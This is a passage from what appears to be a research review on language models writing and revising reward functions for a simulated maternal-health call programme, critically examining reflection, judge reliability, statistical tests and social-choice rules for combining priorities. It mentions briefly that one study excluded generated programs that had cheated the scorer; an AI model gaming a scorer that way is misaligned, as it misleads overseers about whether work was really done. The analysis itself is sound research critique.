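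CARD never uses a true reward, but it does need labels showing which runs succeeded. A call programme has no such labels, because a year of calls does not succeed or fail at favouring older mothers "slightly". A planner's ranking of a few simulated results could replace them. The test would then resemble the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, except that it would be run before training instead of after.

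### Naming the fault before fixing it

In Eureka, the language model writes its analysis and new code in a single reply. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Each reward is a weighted sum of named modules from a pool, each with a written description of its purpose. After a round of training, the language model receives the latest modules, the best earlier ones, the results of both, and the plan behind the latest changes. It must explain what made the score rise or fall, and the prompt forbids it to write code or a plan at this stage. In a later step, it plans which modules to add, delete, modify or replace, giving a reason for each change, and then writes the code.

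The model infers the diagnosis itself, so the new information is the record of what changed and what happened next. Eureka carries forward only the best function from each round. MLREF also records failed attempts, which gives the model evidence that a particular idea didn't work. If every new version scores clearly below the best so far, MLREF returns to the earlier pool. The Decision-Language Model could easily add a record of failures, but returning to an earlier pool would require some way to tell that a round had made things worse.

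A person can also check a stated fault. For example, a health planner can confirm or reject the claim that "the bonus includes women in their thirties, who are not the oldest" without reading Python. The planner could not do this with only an index number.

MLREF has another step that its designers also call reflection. The model analyses the task description and the simulator's code before there are any training results. Liu and colleagues only tested removing both kinds of reflection together, so their experiment can't show how much the diagnosis contributes by itself.

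### Reflection with nothing new to look at

Researchers have doubted for some time that a model can correct itself from its own draft alone. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) among the evidence that many gains credited to reflection depended on outside signals such as tests or error flags. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but Weatherhead and colleagues tested the question again on eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek that were current in 2025.

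The task had clear rules but no single right answer. Each model had to produce four questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The questions had to be clear, need only simple mathematics, and not copy any question already in the test. The models invented questions in half of the 64 sessions and looked for suitable existing trick questions in the other half.

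Three language models judged every question, and a single objection was enough to reject it. The model under test then explained why its rejected questions had failed and wrote itself advice in three forms: keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions. It tried again with each form of advice, and once more with no advice.

The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. However, 85% of the second attempts that failed (484 of 567) failed in the same way as the first. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a match about 75% of the time. The 85% also excludes second attempts that succeeded. If all 197 rejected questions went through four retries, about 28% of the 788 attempts succeeded and 61% repeated the original kind of failure.

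The retries without advice are better evidence. They did about as well as the retries with keywords or instructions. Explanations helped somewhat more on average, but the advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from trying again. In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake and wrongly reasoned that it was not part of the test. On the second attempt, the model proposed the same riddle with the same justification.

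The judges were imperfect and agreed only moderately with human checkers (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The models of late 2026 are also much more capable than those tested and may repeat themselves less. But the tested models had feedback on which of their questions had failed, which a model doesn't get when it simply rereads its own reward function.

Writing a reward for "slightly focus on the oldest" is a similar task, with many possible answers, some explicit constraints and no answer key. A model that interpreted "slightly" as 21 to 1 the first time is unlikely to interpret it differently the second time. The results are less relevant to the Decision-Language Model's step, which only requires the model to recognise the better of two functions, and this can be easier than repairing a bad one. Weatherhead and colleagues also found larger gains when the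 models had existing material to work from, as when they searched for questions (29% to 60%), than when they invented them (17% to 28%). An outcome report may help in the same way, by giving the model something definite to compare with the instruction.

### When the person reflects

Eureka can also revise a reward using a person's comments instead of the statistics. Ma and colleagues had someone watch the simulated humanoid and describe what to change, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward from those descriptions. They then showed 20 people videos of this robot and of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, which ran a little slower but had a safer and steadier gait. The task's official score measures only forward progress, so a search guided by it would have ranked the preferred robot lower.

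In that experiment the person already knew what good running looked like. A planner who writes "slightly" may not have a definite strength in mind, and Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, designed a dialogue for people in that position. They asked 21 participants to define "respectful" behaviour for a simulated agent that picks apples on a small farm shared with three others. The dialogue has several steps:

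1. The system sorts recorded runs into clusters and shows the participant a typical one from each.
2. The participant says whether the agent was respectful, and why.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, guesses which features the participant is relying on and suggests others to consider.
4. The participant accepts or rejects these suggestions, and can go back and revise the earlier answers.
5. The system finds the run it is least sure about and asks the participant to judge that one too.

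For the last step it calculates

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

so a run that the model rates 55% to 45% has an uncertainty of 0.9, and one that it rates 95% to 5% has 0.1.

The whole conversation becomes a prompt, and the language model itself serves as the reward function instead of writing code for one. It reads each new run and classifies it as respectful or not. Kwon and colleagues used a model as the judge in a similar way, and Blair and colleagues used a version of that method as their baseline. The baseline included the participant's comments on example runs but not the reflective dialogue.

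Each participant then labelled 50 runs, some of which were used for testing. The dialogue raised accuracy from 59% to 68% (p = 0.002), with respectful and disrespectful runs weighted equally. In a second study, nine participants decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and accuracy rose from 53% to 65% (p = 0.05). The improvements of 9% and 12% that Blair and colleagues report are percentage points. With two possible answers, a guess is right half the time. In the driving study, a small neural network trained on 30 labelled examples from each person reached 79%, though the dialogue used only six.

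Part of the gain may have another explanation. Participants labelled the test runs after the dialogue, and several said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. If the dialogue moved people towards features that GPT-3.5 had proposed, a model given the dialogue would predict their labels better for that reason alone. This would matter a good deal in a health programme. A planner should be free to change their mind after seeing a call list, but a model that suggests what "at-risk" might mean could also end up setting the priority.

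The apple study shows that people can mean different things by the same word. The participants used 12 features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set. Seven of the 21 went back to revise their answers. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average, which is a short time to spend on an instruction that may direct thousands of calls.

Blair and colleagues suggest that the model could write a reward function at the end of the dialogue, which would take less computation to run but be less flexible. That version would suit a call programme better, because the planner would have just explained who should come first and by how much, and could compare that explanation with one line of code before anyone used it.

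## Does reflection make the reward more faithful?

Behari and colleagues report that, in the health simulation, reflection raised the average normalised score across their sixteen instructions from 0.87 with one-shot rewards to 0.93. Their full table of results gives averages of 0.85 and 0.92, possibly because the text uses an average that leaves out extreme runs. By either set of figures, reflection closed about half of the gap to the reference reward.

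To conclude from this that reflection makes rewards more faithful, one has to accept four premises:

1. The feedback carries information about the instruction.
2. The model can tell which outcome fits the instruction better.
3. The next function it writes improves as a result.
4. The improvement is larger than the same effort would bring if the model simply made fresh attempts.

Behari and colleagues' experiment measures only the end result. Most of the studies that test a single premise are about robots or puzzles, where a good reward is one that gets the task done. These studies can show whether a model uses feedback well, but not whether it interprets "slightly" as a planner meant it.

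### The gain in the health simulation

The table shows nine of the sixteen tasks, with 200 runs for each. The p-values come from one-tailed t-tests of whether reflection raised the score.

| Group the instruction favours | One-shot | After reflection | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer calls after 7pm and registered with an NGO | 0.67 | 0.90 | <0.001 |
| Bottom 12.5% by income | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.002 |
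| Women who do not own their own phone | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.002 |
| Hindi speakers | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.004 |
| Oldest | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.004 |
| Lowest income groups | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.500 |
| Low education | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.680 |
| Prefer calls 10:30am–12:30pm and registered with an NGO | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.985 |
| Youngest and oldest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.999 |

Eight of the sixteen tasks improved with p below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one such result in sixteen tests. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.003. Only the top three tasks in the table meet that threshold.

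A one-tailed test for improvement can't detect a loss. For the youngest and oldest, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.92, and the test gave p = 0.999. Testing for a fall instead gives p = 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, which is below even the strict threshold, so this loss is as well established as the three gains. For mid-morning calls and NGO registration, the p-value for a fall is 0.015.

Behari and colleagues attribute such losses to unnecessary changes to functions that already did about as well as the reference, and they consider the practical difference small. This is plausible for the two tasks that began at 0.94 and 1.00. It doesn't explain the low education result, because that score began at 0.78 and had plenty of room to rise.

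The average gain in the table, 0.064, is still unlikely to be due to chance in the simulations. It is about five times its standard error. Eleven scores rose, four fell and one stayed the same.

A second set of runs makes the gain look less certain. Behari and colleagues repeated the comparison with chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step before answering. They report that this did not significantly improve the scores, but they do not discuss whether it changed the effect of reflection. Their scores average 0.83 for one-shot generation and 0.845 after reflection. Eight tasks improved, seven got worse and one did not change, and the average gain of 0.016 is no larger than its standard error. The first drafts were no better than in the main runs, so reflection had at least as much room to improve them.

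The one-shot score for the youngest and oldest was 0.64 in these runs, compared with 1.00 in the main runs. This difference is far outside the reported margins of error and larger than any gain from reflection in the main table, so the wording of the prompt may matter more than whether the model reflects.

The choice of features improved only modestly after reflection. Average recall over the first eight tasks rose from 0.70 to 0.78, and Behari and colleagues report that recall improved significantly on 13 of the 16 tasks. Average precision over all 16 tasks rose from 0.61 to 0.62. The functions therefore included more of the reference's features after reflection, but about the same proportion of their features were absent from the reference.

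The gain for Hindi speakers can't have come from the features. Every one-shot function already contained the Hindi feature, and precision fell from 0.93 to 0.87 after reflection, yet the score rose from 0.79 to 0.98. Most of that rise probably came from the weights. Since the reference has a weight ratio of 21, weights score higher when their effect is closer to 21 to 1. A loop that always took the candidate with the larger share for the named group could therefore raise the score while moving further from the meaning of "slightly".

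### What the feedback contains

An outcome report has to depend more on the reward function than on which mothers were sampled. In the three pairs of reports that Behari and colleagues print, women aged 21–30 account for about 27%, 12% and 85% of the engaged weeks. The shares differ this much because each pair uses a different sample of 48 mothers. Within a pair, both candidate reward functions are applied to the same mothers, and no group's share changes by more than 3.5 percentage points.

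The groups named in the instruction aren't always the ones that change most. When the instruction favoured middle-aged Marathi speakers, the two candidates differed by 1.4 points in the share for Marathi speakers and 0.9 points in the share for women in their thirties, but by 2.7 points in the share for women who prefer calls between 12:30 and 3:30pm, a group the instruction does not mention. That larger difference could be a side effect of calling different women, or it could be chance, and the model cannot tell which from the report it is given. In two of the three samples, women over 50 had no engaged weeks, so those samples could not help anyone choose a reward for "the oldest". Running each policy on several samples and reporting the range would show the model how much the results vary between samples.

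Better numbers might not be enough, however. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) varied the information a model gets when it revises a reward function for small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the puzzle itself gives no reward until the end. KeyCorridor is a harder puzzle of the same kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function, received the results of a short training run and could revise the function up to three times. The table shows the agent's success rate after full training, averaged over about ten runs.

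| What the model saw when it revised | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No revision (one-shot) | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same numbers and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The numbers, the list and warnings triggered by the run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Success rate measures the goal directly, but showing it to the model helped little by itself. On KeyCorridor, the agents did no better than agents trained without any extra reward (11.7%). Most of the improvement came with the fixed list, which is the same for every run. The list gives general advice, such as not to reward the agent for every step, and could just as well go into the first prompt.

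The warnings are the only part of the text that diagnoses the particular run. They appear to add 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.33 and 0.34). On DoorKey-8×8, the whole difference comes from one run, in which the agent succeeded 1% of the time with the list alone and 100% with the warnings added. Without that run, both averages are about 97%. The warnings may have helped in a hard case, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but one run isn't enough to establish that.

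In the health simulation, the reflection prompt gives only the percentages, with no list of common mistakes. It is therefore closest to the second row of the table, but at a further disadvantage because the percentages don't measure success.

### A judge that may be wrong

In the puzzles, the success rate shows which reward is better, so the results don't depend on the model's judgement of outcomes. The Decision-Language Model instead relies on Gemini Pro to choose the better reward.

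Behari and colleagues report three of the model's decisions. For the instructions about the oldest people and about middle-aged Marathi speakers, it chose the function closer to the reference. For the instruction about technical challenges in reaching the phone, it chose a function with one of the reference's two phone features over a function with both. Behari and colleagues acknowledge that this choice departed from the reference and that such instructions may need human input. But the choice was consistent with the outcome report, so the model may have read the feedback correctly, and the feedback may have been uninformative.

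Three examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the experiment probably produced enough data to do so. Gemini Pro would have made about 6,400 choices, with two per run and 200 runs on each of sixteen tasks. Scoring both candidates for each choice under the reference reward would show how often the model picked the better one. This would be the most direct test of whether the model can judge outcomes, but Behari and colleagues do not publish the figure.

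Kim and colleagues give reasons to expect mistakes. An instruction such as "prioritize older individuals" is ambiguous, and the judge can't assess a reward function in isolation because the function's quality depends on the policy it produces. They argue that collecting more judgements won't remove this noise, since even the same person may answer differently at different times.

Their tuning experiments with Phi-3 Mini also indirectly check a model's judgement, by comparing win rates judged by GPT-4o mini with reward under the reference functions. When they added noise to the training labels, the reward rose for all six tuning methods, but the win rate rose for only two, fell for three and did not change for one.

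They did agree on the larger difference between the Decision-Language Model and the tuned models. A judge may be reliable when the gap is wide but close to guessing when it is narrow, and the printed reports suggest that most of the gaps Gemini Pro had to judge were narrow. A current model would presumably judge better, but it still couldn't recover information that the report leaves out.

### What Proposition 1 proves

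Proposition 1 is Behari and colleagues' theorem that some transformer could find the best weights on a grid of powers of α. It rests on an assumption they call monotonicity: the judge's rating never falls as long as no weight moves further from its right value. The proof describes a simple search and then shows that a transformer can carry out each step:

1. Set every weight to the lowest value on the grid.
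2. Multiply the first weight by α and ask the judge to rate the outcome.
3. If the rating rises, keep the new weight and multiply again. If it does not, go back to the previous value and move on to the next weight.
4. Stop after the last weight.

Adjusting one weight at a time avoids trying every combination. Monotonicity ensures that when the rating stops rising, the weight has reached the grid value nearest to the right one.

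The theorem shows that the search for weights is easy if the features are right and the judge is reliable. Because it assumes both conditions, it can't be evidence that Gemini Pro judges outcomes well.

The monotonicity assumption also fails for a judge that sees only outcomes. Multiplying the reference weights of 0.1 and 2 by ten gives 1 and 20. The ratio is still 21, so the calls and outcomes are the same, and the judge has to give both versions the same rating. Weights of 1 and 2 are each at least as close to the reference as their counterparts in 1 and 20, so monotonicity requires the judge to rate them at least as highly, even though their ratio is 3 and the right ratio is, by assumption, 21.

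The same argument works for any other positive weights if the multiple is large enough. A judge that sees only outcomes and satisfies the assumption must rate all choices of weights equally, which makes the search pointless. Stating the assumption in terms of the ratio instead of the separate weights would repair it, but it would still assume a good judge.

The search also requires comparing each new reward function with the best one so far. The Decision-Language Model never makes this comparison, so it could not carry out the search even with a perfect judge.

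### Whether the next function is better

If general advice accounts for much of the benefit of revising, revision should be compared with a model that has the advice from the start. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison on three models: Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's larger Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights. Every model began with a full description of the puzzle and the list of common mistakes. Each refined run started from the same function as its paired one-shot run and differed only in that the model could then see the training results and warnings, and revise. Each row of the table averages ten pairs.

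| Model | Puzzle | One-shot | Refined | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
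| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences is significant after correction for multiple tests. Refinement may still have had an effect, since five of the six are positive and they average about 8 points.

The test also had little power to detect an effect. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, six of the ten pairs were ties, and refinement won the other four. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a result at least this one-sided. Four untied pairs have 16 possible outcomes, and two of those are entirely one-sided, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. Correcting for six tests raises it to 0.75, so no result could have been significant with that many ties.

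Refinement appears to repair some bad first drafts and to have little to fix in good ones. It can also make results worse. On the puzzle LavaGap, in the main experiment, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with no added reward, 38.2% with a one-shot reward and 54.4% with a refined one. Refinement recovered much of what the first draft had lost, but agents still did better with no added reward.

A system needs some protection against bad revisions. Wang and colleagues stop revising once the success rate in a short training run is high enough. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *R²E*, a system for robot rewards that keeps the five best functions from all rounds and shows the model examples from that pool. They point out that Eureka builds each round only on the best function of the round before, so one bad round can set back the next. With the same language model, Qwen3-Max, and the same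 number of candidates, R²E averaged 2.49 over six tasks and Eureka 1.46, on a scale where 0 is a bare success signal and 1 is the human-written reward.

Both safeguards need a trustworthy score. In the Decision-Language Model, Gemini Pro could compare the winners of the two rounds. This might have prevented the loss for the youngest and oldest, but it would again rely on Gemini Pro's judgment.

### Fresh attempts for the same effort

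In the health simulation, the one-shot system writes one reward function and trains a policy on it, while the reflection system writes four and trains a policy on each. Behari and colleagues didn't include a control with equal numbers of candidates, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of reflection from the benefit of having more attempts to choose from.

Wang and colleagues did include such a control. The model wrote three independent functions, each got a short training run, and the best one went on to full training. This took as many training episodes as refinement. The best of three reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, against 97.6% for refinement, and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, against 86.7%. On UnlockPickup, both reached 24.3%. Refinement's lead on KeyCorridor is large, but neither that lead nor the one on DoorKey-8×8 is statistically significant.

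A rough calculation shows why choosing among fresh attempts works so well. One-shot success on DoorKey-8×8 averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points between runs. That is nearly the spread one would see if 58.3% of functions worked perfectly and the rest failed completely. If so, the chance that at least one of three works is

1 − 0.417³ = 0.93

which almost exactly matches the observed 92.3%. For KeyCorridor, where results were less all-or-nothing, the same calculation gives 67%. The best of three fell short of that, and refinement exceeded it.

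Wang and colleagues measured directly how much depends on the function. If J is the final performance and f is the reward function, the variance of J has two parts:

Var(J) = Var( average J for each f ) + average of Var( J for a given f )

The first part is large when some functions are much better than others, and the second when training on the same function gives different results each time. To estimate both parts, Wang and colleagues trained on each of five functions with the same five random seeds, for 25 runs in total. They then calculated how much the averages for the five functions differed beyond what the leftover noise would produce, and did the same for the seeds.

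| Task | Due to the function | Due to the training seed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The leftover part includes cases where a function works well with one seed and badly with another. The margins of error are wide. The function's share could be anywhere from 66% to 100% for DoorKey-8×8 and from 0% to 90% for KeyCorridor.

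When the choice of reward function matters most, as on DoorKey-8×8, a better function can help a lot. Wang and colleagues take this as support for refinement in such tasks, but it equally supports sampling several functions and keeping the best. Neither approach can help much when training noise matters more, as with the one-legged robot, where training longer with the standard reward improved performance more than any reward the language model wrote.

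A similar breakdown would be useful for the health task, because each run also has its own sample of mothers. If the sample accounts for most of the variation, a model that compares two reward functions on one sample will often choose between them based on differences that would not recur in another sample.

Wang and colleagues also compared refinement with a small population search, using Haiku 4.5 to write the reward functions for both. The search starts with two candidates and picks the better one by success and total reward. Haiku then writes two revisions from the numbers alone, and full training uses the best of the four functions. The search used the same number of model calls and training episodes as the maximum for refinement. It reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, against 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with warnings, though neither difference is significant. The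 search resembles the Decision-Language Model, with two rounds of two candidates, but it uses a real measure of success, and a first-round function can still be selected at the end.

The best evidence for working in rounds comes from Chang and colleagues, who varied the number of rounds and the number of candidates per round. Some of their settings have similar total numbers of candidates, which allows a rough comparison between adding rounds and adding candidates to each round. They report scores for a four-legged robot, a robot hand and a two-handed task with a pen.

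| Total candidates | Rounds × candidates per round | Ant | AllegroHand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 × 16 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 39% |
| 20 | 5 × 4 | 6.1 | 19.1 | 60% |
| 48 | 3 × 16 | 5.8 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 40 | 5 × 8 | 6.6 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 112 | 7 × 16 | 7.7 | 24.1 | 92% |
| 120 | 5 × 24 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 95% |

Twenty candidates over five rounds clearly beat sixteen in a single round, and 40 over five rounds beat 48 over three. Four extra candidates are unlikely to explain the first difference, so building on earlier results does seem to help in robotics. Past five rounds, adding candidates to each round helps about as much as adding rounds. However, the later rounds also have the pool of best functions and separate prompts for exploring, stabilising and combining rewards, which a single round lacks. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain comes from the model reading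 its feedback. As in the puzzles, an independent score determines which functions are kept.

Counting candidates can also understate how much computation revision takes. A revision prompt includes earlier programs and their results, so it is longer than a prompt for a fresh attempt. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured this in 600 runs of evolutionary search, where a model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far. The problems were in scheduling, data transfer and geometry, not reward design. With OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, one edited program used about six times as many tokens as one independent attempt.

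They then gave both approaches the same number of tokens and excluded programs that had cheated the scorer. Evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and search method, and slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on a single geometry problem, it was ahead by 23% to 28%. Matching the number of tokens instead of the number of programs lowered the average advantage only from 9% to 7%, so most of the margins were already small.

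These figures don't show that revision is generally a waste. The comparison stopped when fresh attempts had nearly levelled off but evolution was still improving, so the margins are lower bounds, as Oved and colleagues acknowledge. The result also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by 30% on average on the three scheduling and data-transfer tasks.

In the health system, tokens account for little of the computation, because the prompts are short and every candidate needs a trained policy. Equal effort there means training the same number of candidates. Choosing between the last two candidates could by itself account for the whole gain. Suppose the scores of functions written for one instruction follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The better of two functions then beats the average by 0.56σ, and a judge that picks the better one 75% of the time gains half of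 that, or 0.28σ. For this choice alone to produce the gain of 0.064 in the health simulation, σ would have to be about 0.23, or 0.11 if the judge were always right. Behari and colleagues do not report this spread, so the functions in the second round may have been no better on average than those in the first.

A fair control would have Gemini Pro write four functions from the original prompt, train a policy on each, and pick one using the same outcome reports. This would take the same amount of simulation as the reflection loop. If the functions picked this way also scored about 0.92, rewriting would have no benefit beyond selection, whereas a score of 0.85 would mean the gain came from showing the model the function it had picked earlier. Neither result would show whether a higher score means a better reading of "slightly".

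Kim and colleagues' 2025 run of the loop on Gemini 2.0 also can't show whether reflection makes the reward more faithful, because they did not run the same model without reflection. No one appears to have published a rerun on a model from 2026.

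## Several priorities at once, and the people not named

ARMMAN's staff can make only so many calls a week, so giving an extra call to an older mother means giving one fewer to someone else. Under the equal-weight reward, calls already go where they add the most listening. If a policy does this as well as possible, changing its call list to serve a priority will lower the total number of engaged weeks or, at best, leave it the same.

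A second priority creates a conflict between the named groups as well. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, consider the instruction "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". Let A be 0 for a low-income mother and 1 for anyone else, and let B be 1 for an older mother and 0 for anyone else. Two short reward functions both look like translations of the instruction:

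| Mother | Engaged week under s(1 − A)B | Engaged week under s(1 − A) + sB |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and older | 1 | 2 |
| Low income only | 0 | 1 |
| Older only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The first function rewards only women who belong to both groups, and there may be very few of them. In the simulation of 2,100 mothers mentioned earlier, women over 50 accounted for about 1% of the engaged weeks and women with incomes up to 10,000 for about 58%. If enrolment follows the same pattern and age is unrelated to income, about 12 women belong to both groups. With 210 calls a week, the function would give the solver no basis for choosing who receives the other 198.

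The second function covers everyone the planner mentioned, but the balance it sets between the two groups is accidental. A week of listening counts the same in either group, so the calls go to whichever group responds better. If calls do little for older mothers, those mothers may get none. Neither function gives any reward for listening by mothers outside both groups.

### Dominated choices and the Pareto front

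Suppose a language model has written four reward functions for this instruction. The table gives invented results for each, as the percentage change in listening compared with the equal-weight policy.

| Candidate | Low-income mothers | Older mothers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | +2 |
| 2 | +18 | +8 |
| 3 | +11 | +10 |
| 4 | +9 | +7 |

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Candidate 2 dominates candidate 4, so a planner who cares only about these two groups has no reason to choose candidate 4. No candidate dominates any of the other three, which make up the Pareto front. Switching from one of these three to another helps one group and hurts the other, and the instruction doesn't specify how large a gain for one group would justify a given loss for the other.

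In the Decision-Language Model, Gemini Pro makes this choice when it reads the outcome reports. Verma and colleagues plotted its choices against the alternatives. For some instructions it picked a function on the front that strongly favoured one group, and for others it picked a dominated function. Some of these dominated functions left a named group worse off than with no priority.

### Voting on reward functions

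In their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, the language model writes candidate reward functions but does not make the final choice among them. The method draws on social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. It treats the reward functions as candidates in an election and each clause of the instruction as a voter.

1. Gemini Pro writes reward functions in rounds, as in the Decision-Language Model, but with five rounds of four. All 20 functions go into a pool.
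2. A scorer gives every function in the pool a separate score for each clause.
3. A formula that the user has chosen in advance, called a social welfare function, combines the scores, and the system returns the function with the highest result.

The main scorer uses simulation. For the clause about older mothers, it runs the Decision-Language Model on that clause alone, which yields a reward function for older mothers only. It then counts the points each candidate's policy earns under that function and calculates the relative change from the equal-weight policy, so a score of 0.18 means 18% more points than that policy earns. Another scorer, which needs less computation, prompts the language model to rate each candidate from 1 to 5 on each clause.

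The welfare functions belong to one family, the generalised mean:

f(s) = ( (s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n clauses and p is at most 1. The lower p is, the more the result depends on the worst-served clause. Verma and colleagues test three cases:

- Utilitarian (p = 1) picks the highest sum. In the example above, candidate 1 wins with 32, against 26 and 21 for candidates 2 and 3.
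- Nash (the limit as p approaches 0) picks the highest product. Candidate 2 wins with 144, against 60 and 110 for candidates 1 and 3.
- Egalitarian (p = −∞) picks the highest minimum. Candidate 3 wins with 10, against 2 and 8 for candidates 1 and 2.

None of the three rules can pick candidate 4, but they differ on everything else, and each choice has a drawback. Candidate 1 does almost nothing for older mothers, while candidate 3 adds 8 points of improvement for older mothers but loses 19 for low-income ones.

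The rules' names can be misleading, because the rules balance the clauses of the instruction regardless of how many women each clause covers. A 10% gain for 21 older mothers counts as much as a 10% gain for 1,200 poor ones. Effects on mothers whom the instruction doesn't mention aren't counted.

The user can add clauses to cover the people a priority doesn't name. In one type of clause, the user asks for no change in how the engaged weeks are divided among, say, levels of education. The scorer measures the change by the earth mover's distance, which is the minimum amount of engagement, multiplied by how far it moves between levels, needed to turn one distribution into the other. In another type, the user asks for as many engaged weeks as possible in total.

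The scorer rescales the scores for both types so that the best function in the pool gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The exchange rate between the two therefore depends on the pool. If the candidates' losses range from 2% to 4% of total listening, a two-point difference in loss changes the score by 1. If they range from 2% to 20%, the same difference changes it by only 0.11. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), which is about choosing AI models by carbon, cost and time, warns that under such scaling the same weights can express different trade-offs. So a planner who picks "utilitarian" has not fixed how much listening the programme will give up to protect a group.

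### What the error bound assumes

Simulated scores contain errors, and Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much welfare those errors can cause the chosen function to lose. If every reported score is between α and 1/α times the true score, for some α between 0 and 1, then the chosen function's welfare is at least α² times the highest in the pool.

The proof uses two properties of the generalised mean. Raising a score never lowers the mean, and multiplying every score by a number multiplies the mean by the same number. The chosen function's true welfare is therefore at least α times its reported welfare. Its reported welfare is at least that of the truly best function, because the chosen function has the highest reported welfare. The best function's reported welfare is at least α times its true welfare. Together, these bounds show that the chosen function's true welfare is at least α²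 times the best function's, so the loss is at most 19% when α = 0.9 and at most 51% when α = 0.7.

The bound applies only to positive scores, but the simulation scorer gives a negative score to any function that leaves a group worse off. No reported score can satisfy the error condition when the true score is negative. For a true score of −0.10 and α = 0.9, the reported score would have to be at least −0.09 and at most −0.11.

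Negative scores also break the Nash rule unless they are shifted above zero first. A function that leaves both groups 20% worse off has a product of 0.04, which is higher than the 0.0225 for one that leaves both 15% better off. The bound holds for the 1-to-5 ratings because they are always positive, but they were the weaker scorer. Even a perfect scorer could only pick the best of the 20 functions in the pool.

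### What the rules achieved in simulation

Verma and colleagues simulated 2,100 mothers for 12 weeks with 210 calls a week, about three times ARMMAN's rate of calling in its field trial. They used 12 composite instructions, each favouring high or low values of two of the three features age, income and education. They ran each instruction on 15 instances, for 180 results per method. They drew the probability that a mother listens without a call from ARMMAN's records, but generated the effects of calls artificially and made them depend on the three features. The experiment can therefore compare ways of choosing a reward but can't show how much real women would gain.

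They took "low" and "high" to mean the lowest and highest bracket of each feature, and measured how each named group's listening changed compared with the equal-weight policy. The table gives the sum of the two changes and the smaller change, in percentage points.

| Method | Sum | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|
| First function written | −0.9 | −7.3 |
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2 | −5.3 |
| Model's ratings, utilitarian | 8.7 | −6.5 |
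| Model's ratings, egalitarian | 8.2 | −1.6 |
| Simulation scores, utilitarian | 21.5 | 2.2 |
| Simulation scores, egalitarian | 11.5 | 2.1 |
| Simulation scores, Nash | 20.6 | 2.1 |

With simulation scores, all three rules clearly outperformed the Decision-Language Model. The egalitarian rule is meant to protect the worse-served group, but on average it protected that group no better than the utilitarian rule did, and its sum was about half as large.

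Most of the improvement came from the simulation scores. The two methods based on the language model's ratings also use a fixed rule and the whole pool of 20 functions, but their sums are only about two points above the Decision-Language Model's, which is within the margin of error. Replacing the ratings with simulation scores added another 13 points under the utilitarian rule. Even before any balancing between clauses, Gemini Pro seems to have had trouble judging how well a function served a single one. The 1-to-5 scale may be part of the reason, since it produces many ties among 20 functions.

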